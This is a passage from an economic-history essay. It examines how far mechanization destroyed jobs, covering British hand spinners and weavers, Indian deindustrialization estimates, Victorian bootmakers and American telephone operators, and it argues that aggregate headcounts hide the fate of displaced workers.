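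The comparison with 1851 is the closest to like with like, and on these figures jobs fell by at least 70 per cent. The fall was steeper for women, because men and boys held more than half of the factory jobs. That left fewer than 104,000 for women and girls, at most one for every six or seven hand spinners of 1770. Schneider concludes that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have needed to find a different kind of work. He seems to get this by subtracting the women's factory share, a little under 0.5 per cent, from the original 8 per cent. Because the population had more than doubled by 1851, it is safer to subtract the number of workers, which leaves roughly 600,000 people, or 7 per cent of the population of 1770. Both estimates compare jobs at two dates, and hardly any of the spinners of 1770 were still alive in 1851.

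Demand explains why cotton looks so different from spinning as a whole. Schneider writes that output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, so yarn sales would have had to grow as much to keep everyone employed. Cotton came close, since Baines's figures imply that raw cotton use rose 93-fold over sixty years. Sales of woollen and linen cloth grew far more slowly, partly because customers were buying cotton instead. Some of the new cotton workers had switched from other fibres. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes a contemporary who recalled that between 1770 and 1788 wool spinning disappeared and linen spinning nearly did, as Lancashire turned to cotton.

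A count of spinners alone understates the work the machines created, because it leaves out the boom in handloom weaving, which Allen, in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, dates from the 1780s. Adding all 250,000 of Baines's handloom weavers to the factory jobs of 1851 gives at most 458,000, still well short of 700,000. Even this total overstates the gain, since some of the weaving jobs were older than the machines and most had gone by 1851. Humphries and Schneider add that the extra weaving work went to men in the northern textile districts. However, the calculation leaves out domestic service, dressmaking and other trades where some former spinners surely found work.

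The spinners also matter for The Economist's national starting count of 4.5 million. If it includes 700,000 spinners, they were nearly a sixth of everyone employed, and their disappearance is hard to reconcile with the magazine's statement that the mix of jobs changed little until the 1850s. If it leaves them all out, the count should be about 5.2 million. The rise to 12 million would then be 131 per cent instead of 167, and the employment rate in Great Britain would have fallen from about 65 per cent of the population to 52. The count may include only some of the spinners, because many also did farm work and could have been counted as farm workers.

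### Why nobody counted them

Spinners worked at home, so no employer's wage book listed each worker and no factory inspector visited them. Most also did other work. The introduction to Pinchbeck's *Women workers and the Industrial Revolution, 1750–1850* describes rural women growing food on small plots, grazing animals, collecting fuel and working at cottage crafts. A clerk might not have thought to record an occupation for a woman with several sources of income. Schneider observes that this work left fewer documents than men's work did, so historians could mistake its disappearance for a minor episode.

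Official records made the problem worse. From 1813 the printed baptism registers had a space for the father's occupation but none for the mother's. The 1831 census classified men aged 20 and over by occupation, but the only women it classified were servants. The 1841 census instructions let householders leave out the occupations of wives and children who helped in the family's work without wages. By 1851, when the census asked about women's work in more detail, there were practically no hand spinners left. A historian who starts from these sources will find the women who worked in the mills but miss the far larger number who had worked at home before them.

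Historians of women's work had discussed the loss of hand spinning for decades without measuring it systematically, and most economic historians left it out. Humphries and Schneider report that a search of library catalogues brings up many works on handloom weavers but few on hand spinners, and most of those are about spinning as a hobby. Schneider thinks quantitative historians passed over the subject because it had no ready-made statistics and they had not considered using written descriptions systematically.

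### Part-time work and the parish replies

Schneider may be comparing 700,000 part-time winter jobs with 208,000 full-time ones. *The Industrial Revolution* describes how the jenny made spinning a regular trade for fewer people, with "an immense reduction" in the number who earned a little from hand spinning. Some of the fall in the headcount came from fewer people each doing more of the same work.

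The effect of part-time spinning depends on whether the 700,000 is a number of full-time workers or a count of people. Humphries and Schneider's estimate for 1750 is the first kind, because it divides the fibre by a full-time spinner's output. If the 700,000 is too, and the average spinner worked half the time, then 1.4 million people spun, so twice as many lost work, though each lost less of it. If the 700,000 is instead a count of people who averaged half-time, the work lost was equal to 350,000 full-time jobs. That case is less favourable for Schneider, but the total is still more than 140,000 above the number of factory jobs in 1851.

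A part-time income could also be important to a poor family. If spinning brought in 30 per cent of a household's income, as Muldrew estimated for some, the rest of the family would have had to earn 43 per cent more to replace it. Humphries and Schneider think he overestimated spinners' pay, so the true share was probably lower, but they still call the money a useful supplement, particularly in counties where farm wages were low.

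The parish replies also have weaknesses. About 15,000 parishes and townships in England and Wales ran their own poor relief, so only about one in ten answered, and those were not a random sample. Parish officers, clergymen and other local notables generally wrote the replies, rather than the women themselves, and these writers had an interest in the outcome. A parish with high spending on relief could excuse it by saying there was no work, while an overseer who thought the poor were lazy might say the opposite. Words such as "little" and "irregular" also meant different things to different people. The 34 per cent is fair evidence that shortages of work were common, but it does not measure how many women were out of work.

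Some parishes mentioned the loss of spinning although the commission had not asked about it, so the wording of the questions cannot have prompted these remarks. Humphries and Schneider describe the remarks as nostalgic, and people do tend to remember old trades fondly, but they came from people who had seen the change.

### Other causes of distress after 1815

The 1830s were a bad time in the English countryside for reasons unrelated to spinning. *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2026) shows that more than 10 per cent of men served in the armed forces during the Napoleonic Wars, and that more labour-saving machines came into use where recruitment was heavy. The shortage of workers pushed farmers towards the machines, according to the summary of this research in *Labor shortages and industrial advancement* (Smith, 2026). After 1815 the soldiers and sailors came home to farms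 that now needed fewer people. Men who could not find enough work would have competed with women for farm work.

A shortage of work for women in 1834 could therefore have come from the farms, from the loss of spinning or from both. The timing suggests that the loss of spinning reduced women's work independently of the farms, because complaints about the machines began decades before the wars ended. The 2023 working paper dates the first effects on households to the 1780s. The two causes also made each other worse, because women had spun when there was no farm work. After the machines came, a woman with a few weeks of harvesting had no work for the winter. Humphries and Schneider note that demand for labour on arable farms was falling at the same time.

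A sharper test would compare places where many women spun in 1770 with places where few did. If the machines were mainly responsible, the spinning villages should have had worse shortages of work for women in 1834. Schneider's summary of the matched places combines the two groups, so it shows that work for women became scarcer, but not how much of the change was due to the loss of spinning.

### Whether women chose to stop

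Some scholars argue that women left paid work during the industrial revolution because they preferred housework or leisure. This might have happened in some families. *The Industrial Revolution* mentions places where better pay for weaving made women and children independent and unwilling to compete with the spinning jenny. A family with a well-paid weaver could afford to give up spinning.

Parishes in the low-wage farming counties reported a lack of jobs, and spending on poor relief had soared. If women there had stopped spinning because they could afford to, the parishes should have reported jobs that nobody wanted and less demand for relief. Humphries and Schneider argue that families came to depend on a male breadwinner before men's wages were high enough to support a family. In their view, moralists and reformers then presented this dependence as an ideal. The economic historian Joyce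 Burnette also writes that pay for hand spinning fell and that many rural women were left without work.

Schneider thinks the loss of spinning was probably an important reason women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. This is much harder to establish than the loss itself, because two centuries of changes in schooling, family size, marriage and the law also affected whether women worked for pay, and the evidence on hand spinning stops in the 1830s.

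### Mokyr's doubts about mass unemployment

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Nobel laureate, doubts that technology has ever caused large-scale unemployment. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) accept that the industrial revolution caused considerable distress, but say the evidence is that mass technological unemployment did not occur. They point out that the Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, and the rural rioters of 1830–32 had other grievances, such as low wages and cheap Irish labour. They also find it hard to reconcile a shortage of work with the complaints about long factory hours. They add that most economists had stopped arguing about machinery by the late nineteenth century.

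These points have little bearing on the hand spinners. The riots came more than thirty years after the attacks on spinning machines. Factory workers in Lancashire could be working too many hours while women in Suffolk had no work at all. By the time economists lost interest in the subject, the hand spinners were dead or very old. The cottage workers Mokyr and colleagues name as victims are handloom weavers and frame knitters, who made stockings on hand-operated machines. Factories ruined both trades after 1815, when much of the damage to hand spinning was already done.

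Mokyr and colleagues make a stronger case about the total demand for labour. Early machines could do only a few of the things that people did, and they created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and later for people making entirely new products. This is consistent with the loss of hand spinning. Mokyr and colleagues also warn against trivializing what displaced workers suffered, and say that by many estimates wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

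Schneider does not claim that the spinners' experience was typical. Spinning employed an unusually large share of the population, and its productivity gain was extraordinary. A study of English bootmaking, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), found that established bootmakers rarely lost their work when machines arrived later in the century. The old trade shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it.

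Part of the disagreement is about what "technological unemployment" means. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, examined 153 articles in leading economics journals and found that most definitions of the term were brief and imprecise. Some economists use it for workers in one occupation who lose their jobs to a machine, others only for a rise in unemployment across the whole economy, and few say how long the unemployment has to last. The same evidence can therefore count as technological unemployment under one definition but not another. The parish replies are evidence of it in the first sense, since women in hundreds of places were still short of work decades after the machines arrived.

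Nobody can test the broader meaning properly, because there was no national unemployment rate. The lack of data also weakens The Economist's statement that unemployment generally remained modest. Even a modern labour survey might have missed many of the spinners. Surveys count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so a woman who had given up looking in a village with no work would be counted as outside the labour force.

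## Jobs that moved between regions and countries

Villages in Suffolk lost spinning work while mill towns in Lancashire and Yorkshire were hiring. A national headcount combines these losses and gains, and whether a count shows a net gain depends on how much territory it covers. Suppose a region called the North adopts a new machine and wins customers from the South of the same country and from a foreign country. The numbers in this table are imaginary.

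| Place | Textile jobs before | Textile jobs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20,000 | 60,000 | +40,000 |
| South | 30,000 | 10,000 | −20,000 |
| North and South together | 50,000 | 70,000 | +20,000 |
| Foreign country | 100,000 | 70,000 | −30,000 |
| All three | 150,000 | 140,000 | −10,000 |

A northern newspaper can correctly report that employment tripled, and a national statistician that it rose by 40 per cent, while a count that also includes the foreign country correctly shows a fall of 7 per cent. Half of the North's new jobs are transfers from elsewhere in the country. When the foreign country is included, the jobs lost outside the North outnumber the jobs the North gained.

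A finance minister has good reason to count only domestic jobs, but it is a mistake to use the northern figure to show how machines affect employment in general. The table also doesn't show what happened to the 20,000 southerners, who may have gone north, found other work or found none. A region can regain the jobs it lost without its displaced workers getting any of them.

### From the eastern counties to the West Riding

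In Britain, Lancashire gained cotton jobs and the West Riding of Yorkshire gained wool jobs. East Anglia, Essex and the West Country, which had made woollen cloth for centuries, lost most of their trade. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, the long wars with France considerably sped up the move to Yorkshire. By about 1800 Yorkshire weavers had the flying shuttle and mill-spun yarn, and earned comparatively good wages, while the eastern counties shunned nearly all machinery. The last of the old eastern trade was in camlets, a cloth made for China. It survived until the East India Company's monopoly there ended in 1833 and Yorkshire firms undersold the eastern ones. The serge makers of the West Country lost their trade in the same way.

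Machines explain only part of the move, because some of it came before them. Humphries and Schneider, in the British Academy's *Stranded spinsters*, mention evidence that men's textile work was already clustering in the north-west by the mid-eighteenth century. *The Precocious Mechanization of a Global Industry* (O'Brien, 2019) points out that textile production had also long tended to shift from regions with higher wages to regions with lower ones. Eastern spinners' pay fell from 7 or 8 pence a day around 1750 to 4 pence by around 1790. In 1788 Governor Pownall was still arguing that either their pay must rise or manufacturers must bring in machines, so pay was already low in some places before the machines came.

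By 1800, however, cheap labour is unlikely to have drawn the trade to Yorkshire, where wages were comparatively high. Yorkshire could pay its weavers more and still undersell the east, which suggests that much of its advantage came from the shuttle and mill yarn. The history of spinning also suggests that machinery mattered. Humphries and Schneider found no sign that hand spinning had clustered as men's work had. Women spun in lowland villages, remote uplands and towns all over Britain until the mills concentrated the work in a few districts. Older competition between regions therefore explains a good part of the loss of weaving, but much less of the loss of spinning.

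Researchers at the Cambridge Group for the History of Population and Social Structure have reconstructed men's occupations for the whole country, largely from the fathers' trades in baptism registers. They find that the share of men in manufacturing changed little nationally between the mid-eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries, but rose steeply in Lancashire and the West Riding and fell in much of the south and east. A nearly constant national figure can therefore hide a large movement of jobs between regions. The series also misses most of the spinners, so the southern and eastern losses must have been larger than it shows.

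### Why so few people followed the work

Most people in the losing counties stayed there. The combined population of Norfolk, Suffolk and Essex rose by 41 per cent between the censuses of 1801 and 1831, from about 710,000 to just over a million, while England's rose by 57 per cent. If the three counties had grown as fast as England, they would have had about 110,000 more people in 1831. That figure is a rough estimate of net migration out of the three counties over the thirty years, assuming that their births and deaths ran at the national rate. Lancashire's population doubled over the same period, but most of its newcomers came from nearby counties and from Ireland.

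The settlement laws discouraged long moves. A parish owed relief only to people who legally belonged to it, by birth, marriage, apprenticeship or a few other routes. Until 1795 parish officers could send newcomers home because they might need help later. After that they had to wait until the newcomers asked for help, but a Suffolk family that lost its work in Bolton could still be sent back to Suffolk if it asked for relief. Adam Smith thought the laws were a serious obstacle. Frederick Eden thought Smith exaggerated, and the growth of the mill towns suggests that parishes seldom turned away workers they needed. The laws probably mattered more as a reason to stay put, since a family on low pay at home could count on relief. *The Industrial Revolution* remarks that these relief measures worked well enough to obscure the course of the change.

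Other family members' jobs were at least as great an obstacle to moving. A ploughman's wife could not move to Lancashire for spinning work unless he gave up his job, and the mills had little work for a 40-year-old ploughman. Norwich is also nearly 200 miles from Manchester, which was a very long way to take children before the railways.

Changing trades was easier than moving to another county, and many eastern weavers went into silk. Silk weaving was quick to learn, and the trade soon became overcrowded. Even in the best years they worked for less than the silk weavers of Spitalfields in London, and after Parliament repealed the industry's protection in 1824 they also faced foreign competition. Producers in Manchester and Macclesfield then used improved methods to undersell them. A headcount would show such a weaver as employed throughout, even though he had left one declining trade for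 another.

People who did go north could expect higher pay. James Caird, who toured English farms in 1850 and 1851, put the farm labourer's weekly wage at 11 shillings and 6 pence in the northern counties and 8 shillings and 5 pence in the southern ones. The northern wage was 37 per cent higher, which he attributed to the mills and mines. The gap remained after two generations of factory growth, which is further evidence that few people had moved.

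But rents were higher in the towns and health was far worse. Edwin Chadwick's sanitary report of 1842 gave the average age at death in labourers' families as 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. These figures exaggerate the difference, because a growing town has more small children and therefore more infant deaths. Migrants also gave up their gardens, their neighbours and often the right to claim poor relief where they lived. From 1835, when many parishes were reporting too little work for women, the Poor Law Commissioners arranged for several thousand southerners to move to the manufacturing districts. The scheme ended when trade slumped in 1837.

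### What India lost, and when

India was the world's largest producer and exporter of cotton textiles before Britain mechanized. In the early eighteenth century, British wages were more than four times Indian wages. Broadberry and Gupta (2009) argue in *Lancashire, India, and shifting competitive advantage in cotton textiles, 1700–1850* that this gap pushed British manufacturers towards machines. The advantage had begun to shift to Britain by the late eighteenth century, but expensive raw cotton delayed the full shift until after the Napoleonic Wars.

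Historians call the decline of Indian textile work deindustrialization. Some mean a fall in the number of workers, others only a fall in their share of the population, and the two can happen at different times. The most detailed recent estimates of the numbers come from Nagar's doctoral thesis, *Essays in the Economic History of India* (2024). Nagar's *Indian deindustrialization revisited*, published in August 2026, gives new estimates for 1800 to 1940. The thesis calculates the number of workers by dividing the historian Tirthankar Roy's estimates of India's yarn and cloth output by what one worker could produce. For hand spinning, that was 37 pounds of yarn a year for a woman working full-time.

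| Year | Hand spinners (millions) | Hand weavers (millions) | Net cloth exports (million square yards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 4.35 | 2.65 | 25 |
| 1840 | 3.84 | 2.55 | −198 |
| 1860 | 4.54 | 2.57 | −825 |
| 1880 | 2.89 | 1.68 | −1,332 |
| 1900 | about 0.81 | 2.84 | −2,118 |
| 1940 | 0.81 | 2.10 | −535 |

India's largest loss was in spinning, where about 3.7 million jobs disappeared in the forty years after 1860. Weaving lost 0.9 million jobs between 1860 and 1880 and then recovered. Nagar thinks the industrial revolution was still more disruptive in Britain, which lost about 250,000 cotton handloom weavers and, by an earlier estimate of Schneider's, half a million hand spinners. Together they made up at least 3 per cent of Britain's population, which was no more than a tenth of India's 250 million. India's losses after 1860 were a little under 2 per cent of its population.

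Lost exports account for only a small part of these totals, although popular accounts emphasise them. India's cloth exports peaked in the late eighteenth century at about 50 million square yards a year, less than 5 per cent of the 1,066 million it produced in 1820. The damage was severe in places that depended on exports, such as Dacca in Bengal. A report of 1776 counted 25,200 weavers and 80,000 spinners there working for markets elsewhere. By 1846 imported yarn had replaced most of the hand-spun yarn, and Nagar estimates that 73,846 spinners and 13,230 weavers had lost this work. The figure for weavers seems to be the number who remained, since the 4,410 looms of 1846 would employ 13,230 people at three weavers each. The loss would then be 11,970 weavers.

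Handloom weaving survived in India on a far larger scale than in Britain. In the censuses of 1911 to 1931, textiles still employed a quarter of all industrial workers, and Roy (2009), in *Handloom weaving*, notes that most of these textile workers were artisans. Power looms wove plain cloth quickly, such as the white dhotis that men wore, but were slow at the patterned and coloured cloth of women's saris, which needed frequent changes of yarn. Nagar finds that after 1880 Indians bought the two kinds in nearly constant proportions even when their relative prices changed. Handloom weavers also gained from cheap mill yarn. Hand spinners had no comparable market, because mill yarn was stronger and more even than theirs.

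Weavers who made plain cloth had to change products or leave. According to an 1872 census report reprinted by NCERT, which publishes Indian school textbooks, many of the Koshtis, a community of weavers in central India, had moved to Berar to work as day labourers because they could not compete with Manchester.

Handloom weaving in India shrank again between 1900 and 1940, losing about 0.74 million jobs, even though India was by then raising its tariffs. The cause this time was the flying shuttle, which Indian weavers adopted widely only after 1900. It let each weaver make more cloth, but lower prices did little to raise demand, so fewer weavers were needed. In one town, the weavers resolved to burn their new shuttles and return to the old ones.

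### Mughal decline, British cloth and Indian mills

Historians disagree about the causes partly because they disagree about the dates. In a 2008 article, David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson place most of the decline between 1750 and 1860. They argue that the collapse of the Mughal Empire and a run of bad weather raised grain prices, which made Indian cloth less competitive, especially from 1760 to 1810. They attribute the decline from 1810 to 1860 mainly to the falling price of cloth relative to farm goods, as machine-made goods became cheaper. Nagar objects that yarn consumption in Bengal grew from about 1815 until the 1860s, and doubts that the Mughals had ever done much for farming.

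Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, in *India and the great divergence*, also favour an early date. They find that India's industrial output, and not just industry's share of the economy, fell slightly in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. Nagar's own series falls between 1820 and 1840, by 12 per cent in spinning and 4 per cent in weaving, but recovers by 1860. Part of the disagreement is therefore over whether a temporary fall counts as deindustrialisation.

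Researchers also disagree about what to count as a loss. Indrajit Ray estimated that greater Bengal lost about half a million textile jobs by the late 1840s. Nagar points out that this assumes every yard of imported cloth replaced a yard woven at home. But Indians bought more cloth as it became cheaper, and Roy (2012), in *Consumption of cotton cloth in India, 1795-1940*, finds that average consumption rose even as production declined. Ray's figure therefore estimates how many more textile jobs Bengal would have had if its exports had continued and its own weavers had supplied everything it imported, which is a legitimate thing to estimate but different from the number of people who lost work.

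To separate the effects of trade from those of technology, Nagar built a model of the Indian economy and compared the real India with two hypothetical versions closed to trade, one without machines and one in which Indian mills appear in 1880.

| Weavers in 1880 | Millions |
|---|---|
| No trade, no machines | 3.30 |
| No trade, Indian mills | 1.85 |
| Actual, in the model | 1.69 |

Machines account for the difference between the first two rows, 1.45 million jobs. Trade accounts for the remaining 0.16 million, about 10 per cent of the total. Trade's share reaches 20 per cent in 1900 and falls to 6 per cent by 1940. In 1840 and 1860 it is 100 per cent, or about 0.7 million weavers, but only because the model includes no Indian mills before 1880.

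The small later shares depend on the assumption that an India closed to trade would have built mills as productive as the real ones. Nagar concedes that this is generous, since nearly all the machinery came from abroad. The model also compares what happened with a hypothetical India closed to trade, whereas a job count covers only actual losses. Lancashire took many of the weavers' customers, whether or not Bombay would otherwise have done so, and in 1880 imports supplied 43 per cent of Indian cloth by value.

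British cloth may have caused more of the loss of Indian hand spinning after 1860 than Nagar suggests. Nagar attributes the loss to Indian mills because India's total output of yarn never fell. But weavers in India used about 199 million pounds of yarn in 1860 and only 154 million in 1880, when imported cloth had taken some of their trade. Spinning the missing 45 million pounds by hand would have taken 1.2 million people a year, and 1.65 million hand-spinning jobs disappeared over those twenty years. The drop was also partly due to more expensive raw cotton, since foreign mills had learned to use short Indian fibres during the American Civil War. Yarn consumption rose again after 1880, so the remaining two million or so spinning jobs were lost mainly to mill yarn, most of it Indian.

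Colonial policy is the hardest cause to measure. European governments taxed or banned Indian cloth in the eighteenth century, and British India then kept its own market open until the 1920s. Nagar stresses that British textiles had no preference over other imports until high tariffs already protected Indian mills. But Indians had not chosen free trade, and from 1896 to 1925 the government taxed Indian mill cloth as well as imports. That tax fell on the mills, though, and if anything it helped the handlooms. None of these estimates gives a percentage for colonial policy, and trade's share in the model can't be used as one, because an independent India might also have bought cheap British cloth.

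### Adding India to the British count

Subtracting a starting count of at most 24,300 from Baines's 1835 total of 724,000 gives a gain of about 700,000 jobs in British cotton. The net gain across Britain and India depends on which figure for Indian job losses one subtracts.

| Indian loss by about 1840 | Jobs | What remains of the British gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nagar's upper limit for the fall in Bengal's cotton work | 162,500 | about 540,000 |
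| Fall in all Indian hand spinning and weaving, 1820–40 | 610,000 | about 90,000 |
| Jobs India would have had without trade | about 1.8 million | about −1.1 million |

The last row adds the spinners that the model's 0.68 million missing weavers would have needed, at Nagar's ratio of 3.35 spinners for each two-person loom. It is the least consistent comparison because it compares a change over time in Britain with a hypothetical India. The first row covers only one region. The middle row is the fairest comparison, and by that measure about an eighth of the British gain was net job creation. A reasonable range for the 1830s is from none of the gain to three quarters of it. None of these estimates subtracts the British women who had spun wool and flax, and subtracting them would leave little or no net job creation even in the first row.

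The result depends as much on the date chosen as on the method. India had slightly more hand spinners and weavers in 1860 than in 1820, so there is no loss to deduct. By 1880, 1.2 million spinning jobs had been lost along with the weavers' trade, more than the total number of people Baines counted in British cotton.

Indian mills later displaced hand spinners in China, as British mills had done in India. In 1900 India's net exports were about 240 million pounds of yarn, mostly to Asian markets. Nagar calculates that this equalled the output of 6.49 million hand spinners, more than the number India had lost, though some of the yarn must have met new demand. Mill jobs within India were also concentrated in certain regions. Bombay Presidency had 58 per cent of the country's cotton mill workers in 1939. South Bihar had about 43,000 looms around 1810 and half as many in 1942, and all of Bihar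 and Orissa had two mills.

The early Indian figures are too uncertain for better arithmetic to narrow the range much. O'Brien warns that economic data for Mughal India are not good enough for comparisons with Europe, and India had no general census until the 1870s. Estimates of a hand spinner's yearly output run from 13 to 96 pounds, after Nagar's allowance for preparing the cotton. If the average was 25 pounds instead of 37, spinning lost 760,000 jobs between 1820 and 1840, and the middle row's net gain of 90,000 jobs becomes a net loss of about 160,000.

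## Whether displaced workers got the new jobs

In the chapter that FEE reprinted, Hazlitt cites an 1867 history of machine-made hosiery by William Felkin, a Nottingham manufacturer. Felkin wrote that for forty years most of the 50,000 English stocking knitters and their families did not fully escape the hunger and misery that the machine had brought them. Hazlitt comments that this "seems implausible", but he grants that the rioters who broke stocking machines were rational about their own futures. He thinks their only mistake was to believe that machines permanently reduce the number of jobs, because by the end of the nineteenth century the industry employed at least a hundred men for every one it had employed at the beginning.

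The hundredfold figure can't be right. A hundred times 50,000 is 5 million, almost a third of all workers in Great Britain in 1901. Even if the 50,000 includes families and only a fifth of them were knitters, a hundredfold increase would still mean a million workers, nearly twice as many as the whole cotton industry employed.

Felkin's claim that the knitters went hungry for forty years is harder to judge, because Hazlitt does not say when the period began or which machine he means. William Lee invented the stocking frame in 1589, and the poor knitters of the nineteenth century worked on frames themselves. Forty years is also about as long as a working life, so few people can have been knitters at both the start and the end of the period. Felkin was probably describing a trade that stayed poor while younger people kept joining it. If so, his claim is more plausible than Hazlitt thought, but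 it isn't evidence that the same 50,000 people went hungry for forty years.

### People and totals

Headcounts show how much employment in a trade or town has changed, but not how many people started or stopped working there. Suppose a mill replaces a town's 1,000 hand weavers. Ten years later it employs 1,200 people, including 150 of the weavers. The rest are teenagers, migrants from the countryside and women who had not worked for pay before. Employment has risen by 20 per cent, but 850 of the weavers did not get jobs at the mill. The headcount would be the same if the mill had hired 850 of the weavers and 350 newcomers.

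Employers often have reasons to prefer newcomers to displaced workers. Young people accept lower pay and have more years to use what they learn. If a new machine takes less strength or training to use than the old tool, an employer can hire women or adolescents at lower wages than grown men. If the new work is in another district, single people can move there more easily than parents can.

The speed of the change also matters, because people leave every trade even without automation. If careers last 45 years and a trade has equal numbers of workers at every age, about 2.2 per cent of them retire each year. Employers can cut jobs at that rate by not replacing retirees, but faster cuts require dismissals.

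### Why the handloom weavers stayed

Hundreds of thousands of handloom weavers stayed in their trade after their pay had collapsed. MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a summary of research by Acemoglu and Johnson, explains that they had little other work to turn to. Machines had already taken over spinning, the main related occupation. No other industry was booming, especially in Lancashire, where many weavers lived. Power looms created few repair jobs, and for at least the first two decades of the nineteenth century, the cotton factories did not grow fast enough to employ many weavers.

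There is also evidence that weavers turned down better-paid factory jobs. At home they had set their own hours, while factory workers had little say over their work and faced unsafe conditions. But dislike of the factories can't explain much before the 1820s, because there were so few jobs to refuse. Baines estimated that Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820, which would have employed only a small fraction of the handloom weavers even with one weaver per loom. He counted 100,000 by 1833, so weavers' preferences could have mattered more by then.

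By then, though, the mills mostly employed women and young people. Men over 18 made up only about a quarter of cotton mill workers in the factory inspectors' returns of 1835. Women and adolescents could mind a power loom, and their wages were lower. A weaver of 45 therefore had a poor chance of a job even at a mill that was hiring, while his daughter might get one at once. Her wages could also help him keep working at his own loom, and a headcount would record the family as having gained a job.

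According to MIT, Britain still had twice as many handloom weavers as cotton factory workers in 1820, and the number of handloom weavers did not begin to fall until the 1830s. Counts from the 1820s would therefore have shown steady handloom employment and growing factory employment. Later, the handloom total fell while the factory total kept rising. These totals don't show whether weavers moved into the mills, because they would be the same if every weaver had stayed at the loom until death and the mills had hired only the young.

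### Victorian bootmakers

England's bootmakers are the best evidence that a trade can mechanize without ruining its workers. There were about 220,000 of them in 1851, roughly one worker in thirty, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics' account of Hillary Vipond's research. In the late 1850s manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather, and workers using it could produce more than four times as much as before. The faster stitching pressed employers to speed up every other step. Bootmakers in at least one district went on strike for more than a year to keep the machine out.

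Vipond, an economic historian, used over 170 million individual records from the British censuses of 1851 to 1911 to sort bootmakers by the task they did. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, bootmaking lost 152,000 craft jobs and gained 144,000 new ones. The craft workers included cordwainers, who made whole shoes, and binders, who sewed the uppers. The new jobs were for machinists, riveters and operators, along with foremen and clerks. Vipond attributes the decline of the craft mainly to a lack of young entrants, not to dismissals.

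Simple arithmetic supports this. About two thirds of the old jobs disappeared over sixty years, an average fall of 1.8 per cent a year. That is slower than the 2.2 per cent who would retire each year from a trade with equal numbers at every age. Jobs could still have fallen faster than that in some decades, and the average does not account for the men who retired early because work was short.

Vipond had earlier interpreted the losses differently, in a post for the Economic History Society. Vipond (2020) gave preliminary estimates that about 30,000 women had suffered technological unemployment and 110,000 men had been displaced. The total of 140,000 is close to the later figure of 152,000 lost jobs, but in the later version most of those losses did not put a worker out of work.

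The women who worked as binders may be an exception. Their numbers fell steeply after 1858, by 90 per cent in nearly every county. Sewing machinists, who were also mostly women, did the same job by machine, but they worked mainly in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire. Married binders elsewhere faced the same obstacle to moving as the hand spinners had. The later abstract attributes the decline to young men, so we can't tell from it how the older women fared.

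An ordinary headcount shows almost none of this. The number of bootmakers fell by 3 per cent, from 220,000 in 1851 to 213,000 in 1911, while England's population roughly doubled, so the number per person about halved. The headcount would be the same if factory owners had dismissed 152,000 craftsmen and hired 144,000 other people. It also can't show what happened to the young men who would once have entered the craft. Some surely found better work, while others lost the chance to practise a trade in their own village.

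### American telephone operators

Telephone operators had the opposite experience. Those already in the job suffered, while the next generation of young women mostly found other work. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed automatic switches in over half of the American telephone network, so that callers could dial for themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied the two groups separately in *Answering the Call of Automation*.

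The operators were nearly all women, and in 1920 they made up about 4 per cent of the young, white, American-born women who had jobs. In most smaller cities, AT&T's local companies switched the whole city to dialling within minutes, but similar cities often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, did so in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore compare cities that had switched with cities that had not, using 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched before the 1940 census. In the cities that switched, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

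Individual women are hard to follow between censuses because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch, where descendants had already connected a woman's records before and after marriage. Of the 157,293 operators in the 1920 and 1930 censuses, they traced 27,473 (17 per cent) to the census ten years later. Women whose descendants research their families may not be typical, so the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of women who were underrepresented. They also compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood.

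Ten years later, operators in the cities that changed were about 8 percentage points less likely than comparable operators elsewhere to still be operators, a fall of about a third. Those who were over 25 at the start did worst, and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The change made women of all ages who still had jobs about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations typically paid about 5 per cent less than those of comparable operators elsewhere. The pay estimate uses women's usual earnings in each occupation, so it doesn't capture cases where a woman earned less than was usual for her job.

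Few displaced operators stayed in the telephone business. The conversion raised an operator's chance of having another kind of job in the industry by only about 1 percentage point. Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation*, a blog post about the study, contrasts this with the company's public talk of retraining.

High turnover, up to 40 per cent a year, did not protect the long-serving operators either, because an exchange needed a full staff until the day it changed over and a much smaller one the day after. The older women had also chosen to stay in one of the few occupations that offered women a career.

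The next generation of young women was just as likely to work as the previous one. After a city changed over, the share of working women aged 16 to 25 who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in secretarial work by 0.5, with smaller gains in beauty parlours and office-machine work. Much of the secretarial growth was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Women in their early twenties often found secretarial jobs that paid about the same as operator work, while teenagers were more likely to become waitresses, which paid less.

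The evidence that employment did not fall is a little weaker than it sounds. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the share of young women in work rose by 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43. The lost operator jobs equalled only 0.66 points, so if none had been replaced, the fall in employment would still lie just inside the 95 per cent margin of error. Such a fall is unlikely, and the growth in other occupations makes it less likely still. Employment held up less well in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when other employers had less use for the women.

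A count of all working women in Lawrence would have shown no effect from automation. A count of operators would have shown a collapse, but most of the drop came from young women who did something else instead of becoming operators. Neither count would have shown what happened to a 35-year-old woman who had worked a switchboard for fifteen years and was then out of work.

### Places that recovered and workers who did not

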